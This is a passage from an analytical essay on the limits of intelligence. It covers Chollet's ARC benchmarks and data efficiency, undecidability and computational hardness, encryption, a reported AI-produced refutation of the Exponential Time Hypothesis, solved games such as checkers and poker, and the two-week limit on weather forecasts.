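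Towell's better objection concerns *working memory*, the few things a person can keep in mind and relate to one another at once. He uses the classic estimate of seven, plus or minus two. Later experiments that stop people from grouping items suggest about four. A notebook can store 500 measurements, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time. According to Towell, the owner will not see a pattern that involves hundreds of them at once.

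Some patterns disappear when a person looks at only part of them. For example, a lamp might light when an odd number of ten switches are on. Someone who flips the switches at random and records only nine of them will find no connection between those nine and the lamp, because whatever the nine show, the tenth determines whether the lamp lights.

Anyone who suspects the odd-number rule can check it with pencil and paper, one switch at a time, so calling it "invisible" is too strong. The hard part is knowing what to suspect. Five hundred measurements contain about 1.5 × 10^15 different groups of seven, and a person who checked one group per second would need 47 million years. People may therefore have enough evidence to find the rule but be unable to do enough calculation to find it.

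This matters for Chollet's bound because, according to Towell, Chollet treats a machine's larger working memory as an advantage separate from intelligence. But Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence explicitly includes memory. It also counts experience as the information that an optimal learner could have extracted from the data, so a person who misses a pattern for lack of working memory scores lower for failing to use information they received.

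Towell's main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of hundreds or thousands of amino acids, and its shape depends on how they all affect one another. Biologists had worked on the problem for decades, with supercomputers, before AlphaFold largely solved it. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had painstakingly determined. Being able to use far more data than anyone could hold in mind doesn't make it an efficient learner in Chollet's sense.

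Working memory also doesn't limit everything people learn. Towell points out that most of the brain's pattern-finding is unconscious, and that it can handle patterns too complex to put into words, as when a mechanic just knows that an engine is about to fail. He takes such hunches as a sign that people perceive more than they can think about. But they also show that the brain can learn some complicated patterns without passing them through working memory.

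### Do tools make up the difference?

According to Towell, Chollet answers that people can get most of a machine's advantages in speed, memory and recall from external tools. He had made a similar argument in an earlier essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Chollet's summary, which describes the brain as one module in a larger system of tools, culture and other people. On this view, people are held back today by their environment rather than their brains.

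Much of this is true, since tools and accumulated knowledge account for most of what modern engineers can do that people 20,000 years ago could not. But tools can make people far more capable without making them better learners. A textbook, for example, raises its reader's skill, the top of Chollet's fraction, by supplying more information, which also raises the bottom.

Chollet wrote in 2019 that pooling many people, or giving them external resources, only incrementally widens the range of problems they can solve. Machines can use tools too. A person with a calculator can match a computer at arithmetic, but would still trail a machine that was better at deciding what to calculate.

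### Learning from three examples, or from none

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), around his definition. The puzzles have an average of 3.3 example pairs of coloured grids each. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as a little counting and geometry, and the ideas that objects don't vanish and that some things pursue goals.

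Towell's best evidence that people are near-optimal learners is out of date. It is that people score about 85 per cent on ARC, while AI systems with far more data score much lower. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in a contest whose results were released in December 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. Her system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

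In 2019, Chollet argued that his first test, ARC-AGI-1, could measure a human-like form of general *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. In a later comment, reproduced on Willison's AI blog, he more modestly called it the most basic possible test of that ability. He thought failing it meant being almost unable to adapt.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and tests more of what learning involves. It uses simple video games without instructions. The player has to discover what the buttons do and what counts as winning, and scores higher by using fewer actions. People can solve all the games, but the best AI model at launch scored 0.5 per cent. The table shows later scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal.

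| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms. With it, only the notes the model writes carry over from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

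This comes close to a test of Towell's point about notebooks. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with notes alone and 99.9 per cent when it kept its train of thought. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it still scored 96.7 per cent with the Adapter when the testers set its reasoning effort to none. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar increase for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after the company let it keep its reasoning and condense its history.

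For these models, written notes were clearly a poor substitute for keeping a train of thought. But a person playing a game already keeps their train of thought, so the comparison shows how much a learner can lose without one, not how much people would gain from a larger working memory.

The number of actions is more informative about human learning. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96 per cent of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average. Players therefore used about twice as many actions as a newcomer to the game needed, and possibly more, since Astra's play may not have been the best possible. That gap is much larger than the marginal gain that would remain if people were already close to the best possible learner.

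However, Astra had learned from a huge amount of text before it saw its first game, and the human players had years of life experience and perhaps experience with video games. In a 2019 paper, Chollet advises against using a test like this on systems with more extensive built-in knowledge than the test assumes, because the extra knowledge could explain a good score. ARC-AGI-3 measures how much a player learns from each action within a game, without adjusting for what the player learned beforehand.

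At the launch, Chollet told Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* that the games involve the right ingredients of human intelligence, but on a tiny scale. A player learns for five or ten minutes rather than continually for decades, as people do, so even a near-perfect score would not amount to human-level intelligence. According to Live Science, ARC Prize said of Astra's result that closed games with fixed rules don't capture how open-ended the real world is. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

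### A childhood and a library

People seem to have their biggest lead in the information that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out. Adults speak roughly 12,000 words a day within earshot of a young American child, or about 44 million words in ten years. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, roughly what 600,000 children would hear in ten years.

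That ratio exaggerates how much better children learn, because the model learns far more than a child does, including how to write in dozens of languages and a good deal of law, medicine and programming. A fairer comparison would give both the same skill to learn. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, limits entrants to at most 100 million words of training text, about what a child might have encountered by the age of 13. The first year's winning models outscored models trained on trillions of words on the contest's tests of grammar and language understanding. The gap between children and machines in learning basic language skills is therefore much smaller than a factor of 600,000.

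Children also inherit a good deal from evolution, but the genome is too small to specify the brain's connections one by one. It contains about six billion bits, at two bits per letter, while the brain has a few hundred trillion synapses, or some 50,000 for every bit. Chollet describes evolution as a very narrow channel for information, which can record only facts that stay true for a very long time and affect survival. He therefore expects inborn human knowledge to be limited and largely shared with other primates.

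Even a few inherited bits can replace a lot of data. Someone who already knows that the world consists of solid objects that persist doesn't have to learn this from billions of images, and evolution may have needed millions of generations to find the right bits. Chollet's formula counts inborn knowledge about the world against a learner, but not inborn ways of learning, which he regards as intelligence itself. That is reasonable for comparing two finished learners, but it means that the human score benefits from a very long evolutionary search without any deduction for it. A language model's training has to do much of what evolution and childhood do for people.

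The senses supply far more data than speech. By a common estimate, one eye sends the brain about ten million bits per second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake 12 hours a day has received about 6 × 10^14 bits from one eye. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens contain perhaps 1.4 × 10^14 bits, at four characters per token and one bit per character. By this measure, the child has received more data than the model.

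Most of those visual bits are redundant, however, since a nursery wall looks much the same from one second to the next. Children born blind learn to talk and reason well without any, which suggests that the quantity of data isn't what makes children efficient. It may matter more that children can choose what to look at, drop a spoon to see what happens, and ask questions. A learner who picks the next experiment can rule out far more hypotheses per observation than one who reads whatever comes next.

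A machine may not have to match this efficiency. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, argued to Chollet that AI models have the advantage of seeing everything. He asked why, if their training covers every situation, it would matter whether they could handle a new one. Chollet answered that intelligence is the ability to handle situations you haven't prepared for, and that the rest is memorisation.

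Patel's point holds for tasks with many records, especially since copies of a model can all use what one of them has learned. It fails where those records don't exist. A doctor treating the first cases of a new disease can't wait for a million more, and a physicist may get only one run of an expensive experiment.

### Training on less

Researchers have begun to measure how much more machines can learn from limited data. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how much language models could learn from just 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. They let the models read the same text many times, discouraged memorisation about 30 times as strongly as usual, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. By extrapolating their results, they estimated that the best combination of these techniques could match a standard method with 5.17 times as much data.

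The standard method was therefore extracting at most about a fifth of what the text could teach. Unlike in the case of the person and the notebook, extra computation here recovered evidence that the learner would otherwise have wasted. These gains can't continue forever, because the text and prior knowledge limit what can be learned, but nobody knows how far below that limit the improved method still is.

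ARC is a harsher test of the same kind, since a model can start with no knowledge and see only about 1,000 puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in this way. Training took an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The model solved 44 per cent of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, more than many large language models, but only 7 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2.

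Others have since gone further on the harder puzzles. Faisal reports that a model trained from scratch scored 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. It has 76 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, far fewer than a modern language model has. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because models trained from scratch can still see different numbers of practice puzzles. A child can also solve many of these puzzles without having seen one before, though the child has had several years of looking at the world.

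A direct test of whether people are close to the bound would need a machine that starts with roughly what an infant knows and learns from roughly what a child sees, hears and tries. If it learned as much as the child from a tenth of the experience, people would be at least a factor of ten below the best possible learner. Nobody has built such a machine. Failure to build one would be weaker evidence that people are close to the bound, because it might reflect only the engineers' limits.

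## Which problems stay hard however intelligent the solver?

A learner can have all the data it needs and still fail, because finding the answer may take too much calculation or, for some questions, be impossible with any amount of it.

### Questions that no program can always answer

A program of only a few lines can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that it would never stop. The *halting problem* is to find one method that determines, for every program, whether it will stop.

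Turing's proof that no method can always tell whether a program will stop uses the same trick as Legg's later proof about predictors. Suppose a checker could do this. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker is impossible.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem follows from the fact that no program can solve the halting problem. If some set of axioms proved only true statements and could prove whether each program halts, a computer could solve the halting problem by listing all the possible proofs until it reached the one it needed. So for any reliable set of axioms, some programs run forever although the axioms can't prove it. Adding axioms can settle some of these cases, but others always remain.

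Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends the result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. No virus scanner, for example, can correctly tell for every program whether it will ever delete a file. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, concludes that a superintelligence could understand another one, or itself, only by simulating it, which would take at least as much computation as running the original.

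Rice's theorem rules out a method for checking what every program does, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, always does what its specification requires. But the team had designed seL4's 8,700 lines of code with that proof in view, and a mind that nobody designed to be checked might be impossible to check in practice.

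Undecidability also applies to people and machines alike, so it doesn't limit how far one could surpass the other. Strictly speaking, it doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A program running on one must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so watching it for long enough would always show whether it halts. But just 300 bits of memory have 2 × 10^90 possible states, so the practical obstacle is how long the answer could take.

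### When each extra item doubles the work

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, n:

- **P** contains the problems whose work grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method, for example, takes about n² steps.
- **NP** contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, whether or not they are quick to find. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, give the example of Sudoku.
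- **Exponential time** means that each extra item multiplies the work by a fixed factor. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in chess, generalised to an n-by-n board, takes exponential time.

Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are not in P, but nobody has proved it. The hardest problems in NP are *NP-complete*, which means that a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for all of NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, which Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, describe as a puzzle with n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for up to three switches, and at least one must be in its named position. For example, a rule might require switch 4 on, switch 7 off or switch 9 on. The task is to find a setting of the switches that obeys every rule. Trying every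 setting of 100 switches would take about 10^30 attempts.

If computers became 10^32 times more powerful, the gain would be very roughly the ratio between the computing power the Sun's whole output could run and the computing power that might be enough to match a brain. For a problem that takes 2^n steps, the largest solvable n would rise by log₂(10^32), or about 106, so someone who could handle 100 switches before could handle 206. For a problem that takes n³ steps, the largest solvable n would be multiplied by the cube root of 10^32, or about 46 billion.

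A better method can help more than all that hardware. Before 2026, the best methods for 3-SAT took roughly 1.31^n steps for n switches. With enough computation to try every setting of 100 switches, such a method could handle about 257 switches.

### The argument that hardness caps superintelligence

Planning, scheduling and design involve searching huge numbers of possibilities, and many of these problems are NP-complete or harder in their general form. If each extra element doubles the work, a machine with a million times more computing power than a person would be only slightly better, because it could handle only about 20 more elements. Raye adds that a superintelligence might use cleverer shortcuts but could not change a problem's complexity class. Adams (2026) similarly argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that hardness is a better guide than intelligence to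 what AI can do.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, calls this conclusion highly unlikely because it depends on many questionable premises. One such premise is that the hardest cases are the ones that matter. As *10 quick takes about AGI* points out, NP-hardness is about methods guaranteed to work on every possible case.

The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of places, can be far easier in practice than in the worst case. The best methods with a guaranteed limit on running time take roughly 2^n steps for n places, or about 10^7,519 steps for 24,978 places in Sweden. Researchers nevertheless found the shortest route through those places and proved it optimal, using the equivalent of 85 years on one computer, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*. At a few billion steps per second, that is only about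 10^19 steps. This was possible because a good route on a map rarely jumps across the country and back, so a program can rule out enormous numbers of routes at once.

Most of that effort went into proving that the route was the shortest possible. Keld Helsgaun found it in March 2003, and by June the researchers knew that no other route could be even 0.01 per cent shorter, which would have been close enough for a delivery company. The proof took until May 2004.

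However, approximation doesn't always make a problem easier. If every rule in a 3-SAT puzzle mentions three different switches, setting the switches at random satisfies seven-eighths of the rules on average. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee noticeably more than that, even for puzzles where some setting satisfies every rule.

The hard cases also tend to be rare in nature. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models, yet many proteins fold within seconds, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many of them well. Evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably, so a random amino-acid chain might be much harder to predict.

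Finally, a machine doesn't have to solve a problem perfectly to do much better than people. Even a chess program that skips unpromising lines does about six times as much work for each extra half-move (a move by one player) that it looks ahead. A factor of 10^32 in computation therefore adds only about 41 half-moves, or about 20 full moves. But a player who could see 20 moves further than a grandmaster would win almost every game. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues more generally that small advantages in intelligence can have disproportionate effects.

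These replies refute the claim that hard problems keep machines close to the human level, but they are weaker when someone has deliberately made a problem hard.

### Encryption

A good cipher has no structure that an attacker can exploit, and an almost correct key is useless. AES, a widely used cipher, can have a 128-bit key. A machine testing 10^18 keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try every possible key. A machine 10^32 times faster would finish in a few trillionths of a second.

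The defender can offset even an enormous increase in computing power by switching to 256-bit keys, which makes encryption only about 40 per cent more work. The faster machine would then need about 37 billion billion years. A large quantum computer could reduce the search to roughly the square root of the number of keys, but that would still leave 2^128 steps.

This assumes that the attacker has no shortcut, which nobody has proved for AES. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't be enough, because it would concern worst cases, not typical keys. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found a mathematical shortcut that broke SIKE, a candidate for encryption that quantum computers couldn't break, in about an hour on an ordinary processor.

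Basu and Sabin report that, by late November 2026, AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption. They quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was "virtually certain" that AI companies had unpublished cryptographic breakthroughs. He cited several sources he considered reliable, but outsiders can't check his claim.

No intelligence can break a *one-time pad*, a cipher whose key is random, as long as the message and never reused. Every message of that length is equally consistent with the coded text, so the attacker faces a learning limit rather than a compute limit. The pad is inconvenient because both sides must share a long key in advance.

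Attackers can also bypass the mathematics of encryption by taking over a computer and reading messages before it encrypts them. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that found nearly a thousand Linux flaws that would let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. Even strong encryption therefore can't protect a message from a superintelligence that can compromise the people or machines handling it.

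### Rules that are too hard to learn

Encryption also shows that some rules are practically impossible to learn, even from plenty of data. Suppose a cipher uses a 256-bit key to generate an endless stream of bits, and the program, including the key, is 10,000 bits long. Solomonoff induction would make at most 10,000 wrong predictions about the stream and then predict it perfectly. If the cipher is secure, any learner that could be run in practice would do hardly better than chance, however much of the stream it saw.

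In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used this idea to find limits on learning. In *public-key encryption*, anyone can encode a message, but only the owner of a secret key can decode it. An attacker can encode as many messages as they like and use them as training examples. The decoding rule is a fairly small circuit, so a fast method for learning every small circuit from examples would learn to decode messages. If the encryption is secure, no such method exists.

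The hidden rule can look simple. Suppose the earlier lamp, which lights when an odd number of switches are on, now has 1,000 switches and depends on an unknown subset of them. The learner sees how the lamp responds to random settings. If the lamp never makes a mistake, a little over 1,000 observations are enough, and solving the equations they give takes about a billion steps.

If the lamp is wrong one time in ten, about 1,900 observations contain enough information in principle to identify the subset, but finding it becomes extremely hard. A learner could pick 1,000 observations, hope they are all correct and solve the equations as before, but that would work only about once in 10^46 tries. Cryptographers know better methods, but the computation they need still grows almost exponentially with the number of switches. Some newer encryption systems rely on the difficulty of a closely related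 problem.

A learner that can experiment avoids this problem by turning on one switch at a time, 21 times each, and taking the majority result. After 21,000 trials, it would almost certainly know the whole subset. Choosing the experiment helps far more here than any realistic increase in computing power.

Similar gaps appear when nobody is hiding anything on purpose. Imagine a million people, any two of whom know each other with probability one half. The largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will have fewer than 40 members. If 100 of the people were then all introduced to one another, an exhaustive search could therefore find them, but the standard fast methods need a group of roughly 1,000.

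None of this means that useful learning is usually hard. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training even a network of three artificial neurons is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of parameters. The proof concerns the worst possible data, which data from language, images and physical processes doesn't seem to resemble. Nobody can fully explain why, so it is hard to tell which scientific questions will be as learnable as language and which will be more like the faulty lamp.

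### Is the Exponential Time Hypothesis false?

Many estimates of hardness rely on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. According to the hypothesis, there is some fixed ε > 0 for which no method can solve every 3-SAT puzzle with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. If it is true, better methods could shrink the exponent only by a limited factor.

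On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an AI-produced proof that the hypothesis is false. The new algorithms take

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, where O hides a constant factor. The exponent is n divided by a number that grows very slowly but without limit, so it eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

Dias and Lima explain one version of OpenAI's method, which counts the settings of the switches that obey every rule. Counting is much easier if the switches split into groups with no rules in common. For example, two groups of 50 take 2 × 2^50 attempts instead of 2^100. Hard puzzles don't split this way, so the algorithm gradually changes each one into puzzles that do.

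Three switches have eight possible settings, and five of them obey both the rule "switch 1 or 2 is on" and the rule "switch 2 or 3 is on". To find that count, the algorithm replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, which makes the count 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The algorithm also computes the slope there, −2, and follows the line back to T = 0 to get the answer, 5. Larger puzzles give curves instead of straight lines, so the algorithm needs more readings.

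The result has held up well so far. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI had also released a version with a slightly weaker bound in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. Two computer scientists soon posted simpler proofs. Fortnow hadn't checked the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that ETH was false. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues treat the refutation as settled in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026).

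Expert review was slower. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo and Paturi were helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams, a prominent critic of the hypothesis. In early December, Eurasia Review still described the results as claims. ETH is very probably false, given the two announcements, the machine-checked proof and the simpler versions written by people.

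### What would change if it is false

In practice, almost nothing would change. Dias and Lima calculate that if the hidden constant is 3, OpenAI's general bound beats trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10^126 switches. They also work out the proof's constants for puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, where it guarantees an improvement only if the total number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. The algorithm might do better than the proof guarantees, and later algorithms might have smaller constants.

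Most of the theory also holds with small changes. Brunner and colleagues propose going back to a weaker hypothesis from 1990. In its 3-SAT form, the hypothesis is that no method solves the problem in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict this, and many results based on ETH still hold with a slightly smaller exponent.

Even refuting the weaker hypothesis might not help much. If an algorithm took 2^(n^0.9) steps, it could handle 167 switches with the computation needed to try every setting of 100. With 10^32 times more computation, it could handle 373, compared with 206 by trying every setting. That improvement is still far smaller than the gains for problems in P.

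Many other NP problems gain nothing from the new algorithms. Fortnow's example is the travelling salesman problem, which needs too many switches when translated into 3-SAT. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for problems whose solution has to be connected, like a road network. The natural translation turns n items into about n log n switches, which makes the exponent in the new bound larger than n, so the advantage disappears.

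The refutation doesn't directly break existing encryption either, as NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* notes. So the cryptographic arguments that some rules are hard to learn still stand. The limits on learning that depend on ETH, however, would need a weaker assumption. Brunner and colleagues discuss one family of replacements that Xiaoyu Li proposed in a paper on learning theory. The new algorithms already rule out some of these assumptions but leave others open.

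More importantly, recent refutations give us reason to trust unproven limits less. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted one hypothesis after two others about everyday computations had already been refuted. One was that checking whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero takes about n² steps. The other was that finding the shortest routes between every pair of n places takes about n³ steps. Researchers using AI overturned these hypotheses within weeks. A problem that nobody can solve quickly may still have a fast solution, and a more intelligent solver is more likely to find it.

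AI may also prove that some limits exist. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published competing proofs of a conjecture by Valiant about the *permanent*, a sum calculated from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. The permanent of a 13-by-13 table has more than six billion terms. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that, if Anthropic's proof is right, no solver, however intelligent, can use only additions and multiplications to compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the table's size. The proof-checking software Lean has checked the logic, but according to Anthropic's notes, no human mathematician has checked the proof. The proof also leaves P versus NP open.

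## Where is human performance close to the best possible, and where far below it?

The time needed to compute perfect play in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board, but computers have completely solved some of the smaller games that people play. In those games we know exactly what the best possible play is and can compare human play with it.

### Games with a known best result

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. The team worked backward from finished games to find the correct result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until they reached positions whose results they already knew. They could skip most of the roughly 5 × 10^20 possible positions because proving that a player can avoid losing requires finding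 only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

Marion Tinsley had already come so close to this limit that even a perfect player would rarely have beaten him. He lost about seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995, two of them to Chinook, the program Schaeffer's team built. He won their 1992 match by four games to two, with 33 draws, and withdrew from their 1994 rematch because of illness after six draws.

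In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a form of poker with two players and fixed bet sizes. Because the cards are hidden, perfect play means following a strategy, including how often to bluff, that no opponent can beat on average. An ideal opponent could win at most about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand from the team's program. Someone who played against it 12 hours a day for 70 years couldn't reliably tell it from a perfect player, because so small a loss would be indistinguishable from bad luck.

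Professional poker players seem further from perfect play than Tinsley was. In 2008 an earlier Alberta program, Polaris, narrowly beat a group of them. Researchers later calculated that an ideal opponent could have won more than 200 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Polaris. Professionals consider 50 thousandths a good win rate, so the group had failed to exploit weaknesses worth more than four times that.

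Computers have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, about 423 trillion positions. They worked backward from every possible checkmate to build tables of the best move in each position. One win in the tables takes 549 moves. Grandmasters can struggle even with much simpler endings. In the late 1970s Walter Browne, a US champion, bet that he could win with a king and queen against a king and rook defended by a computer using such a table. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but Browne failed to win within the 50 allowed. He studied the ending, tried again two weeks later, and won on the last permitted move.

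### How far past people the machines went in chess and Go

Nobody has fully solved chess, so we can only estimate how far the best players are from perfect play. Magnus Carlsen's peak Elo rating of 2,882 is the highest any person has reached. The best programs are rated around 3,600, though their ratings come mostly from games between programs. If the scales matched, such a program would score about 98 per cent against Carlsen at his peak.

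Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth estimated the rating of a perfect player by measuring how players' mistakes shrink as their ratings rise, then extending the trend to zero mistakes. They also arrived at about 3,600. But they used an engine of the time to identify mistakes, so a player could reach that rating and still make mistakes the engine didn't detect.

Draws also limit how large a rating lead a perfect player could have. Most experts think perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Suppose a top engine would draw 98 games in 100 against a perfect player and lose two. The perfect player would score 51 per cent, a lead of only seven Elo points. Against someone who drew two games in 100 and lost the rest, the same player would score 99 per cent and lead by about 800 points. Top engines already draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position, so developers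 test new versions from openings that favour one side. This suggests that top engines have little room left to improve, although two engines could also draw because both overlook the same wins.

Handicap games are another way to measure the gap. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 in a match where Komodo started each game without a knight. More recently, a version of the engine Leela trained to play with such handicaps has won many fast games against grandmasters.

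In Go, machines moved further ahead of humans. Leading professionals used to guess that they would need a head start of about three stones (extra pieces placed on the board before play) against a perfect player. In January 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, improved more slowly as training went on. According to DeepMind, it took three days to pass the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which was rated 3,739. By day 21 it matched a later version rated 4,858, and by day 40 it had reached 5,185. It therefore gained about 1,100 points in 18 days, then about 330 in the next 19. These ratings come largely from games between DeepMind's own programs, which can exaggerate differences in strength.

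Smaller gains don't prove that a program is nearly perfect. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games by steering them into a type of position that KataGo misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15.

### Chaos and the two-week limit on weather forecasts

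Perfect play is possible in principle in a board game, where both players can see everything that matters. But weather forecasters start with imperfect knowledge of the atmosphere, and their errors grow the further ahead they forecast.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurements can't extend weather forecasts indefinitely, because small features of the atmosphere change faster than large ones. An error the size of a cloud spreads to the surrounding storm within hours, while an error the size of a storm takes days to affect a continent. If errors of every size doubled every two days, halving the initial error would always add two days to the forecast, and there would be no fixed limit.

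In the standard theory of turbulence, halving the size of an error multiplies the time it takes to double by about 0.63. Suppose the last doubling, up to the size of a continent, takes five days. The one before it takes 3.2 days, the one before that takes two, and so on. Even infinitely many doublings add up to only 5 / (1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days. Measuring ever smaller details therefore extends the forecast by less and less, and no measurement could extend it past that total. Researchers call this the real *butterfly effect*.

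Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), describe how tiny errors grow in detailed physical simulations. The errors grow fastest where moist air rises and forms clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours they have completely changed the pattern of clouds. Waves then carry the differences outward, and after about two weeks they affect even the largest weather systems. Today's measurements are too imprecise for this to be the main problem in forecasting, and it would become so only if initial errors fell to about a tenth of their current size.

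The two-week limit on weather forecasting is older than Lorenz's argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Later estimates for single forecasts outside the tropics are about 15 to 17 days.

Vonich and Hakim questioned this limit using GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, using the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere at each. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, and repeated this many times. The adjusted starting conditions cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In a subset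 of 61 cases, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual test, a correlation of at least 0.6 between predicted and actual departures from normal conditions.

However, Vonich and Hakim chose the starting conditions using the weather they were trying to predict. In the 61 cases, they fitted the forecasts to the following 32 days, so all 27.5 days of useful skill fell within the fitted period. In the full set, they fitted only the first 14 days. After that, errors grew at about the ordinary rate and the advantage disappeared near day 30, roughly as we would expect from a good forecast started on day 14. But the starting conditions contained only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they had to reproduce, so they couldn't simply have stored that weather.

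The improvement also didn't transfer well to another AI model, Pangu-Weather. The adjusted starting conditions cut its day-four error by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast, apparently because some of the adjustments had corrected GraphCast's own faults. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, confirmed that errors in the starting conditions are hard to separate from errors in the model, since adjusting GraphCast itself improved its forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting conditions. When they accepted only changes to the starting conditions that improved both models' forecasts, the gap between the two models' improvements narrowed from 64 per cent to 10 per cent, so part of the original gain probably came from more accurate starting conditions.

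AI models may also be the wrong tool for testing the limit of weather prediction. Selz and Craig tested six of them, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. When they ran Pangu-Weather in steps of one hour instead of 24, tiny errors grew much faster, and the range of its useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. A model that skips the fast processes can learn their average effect without their rapid error growth.

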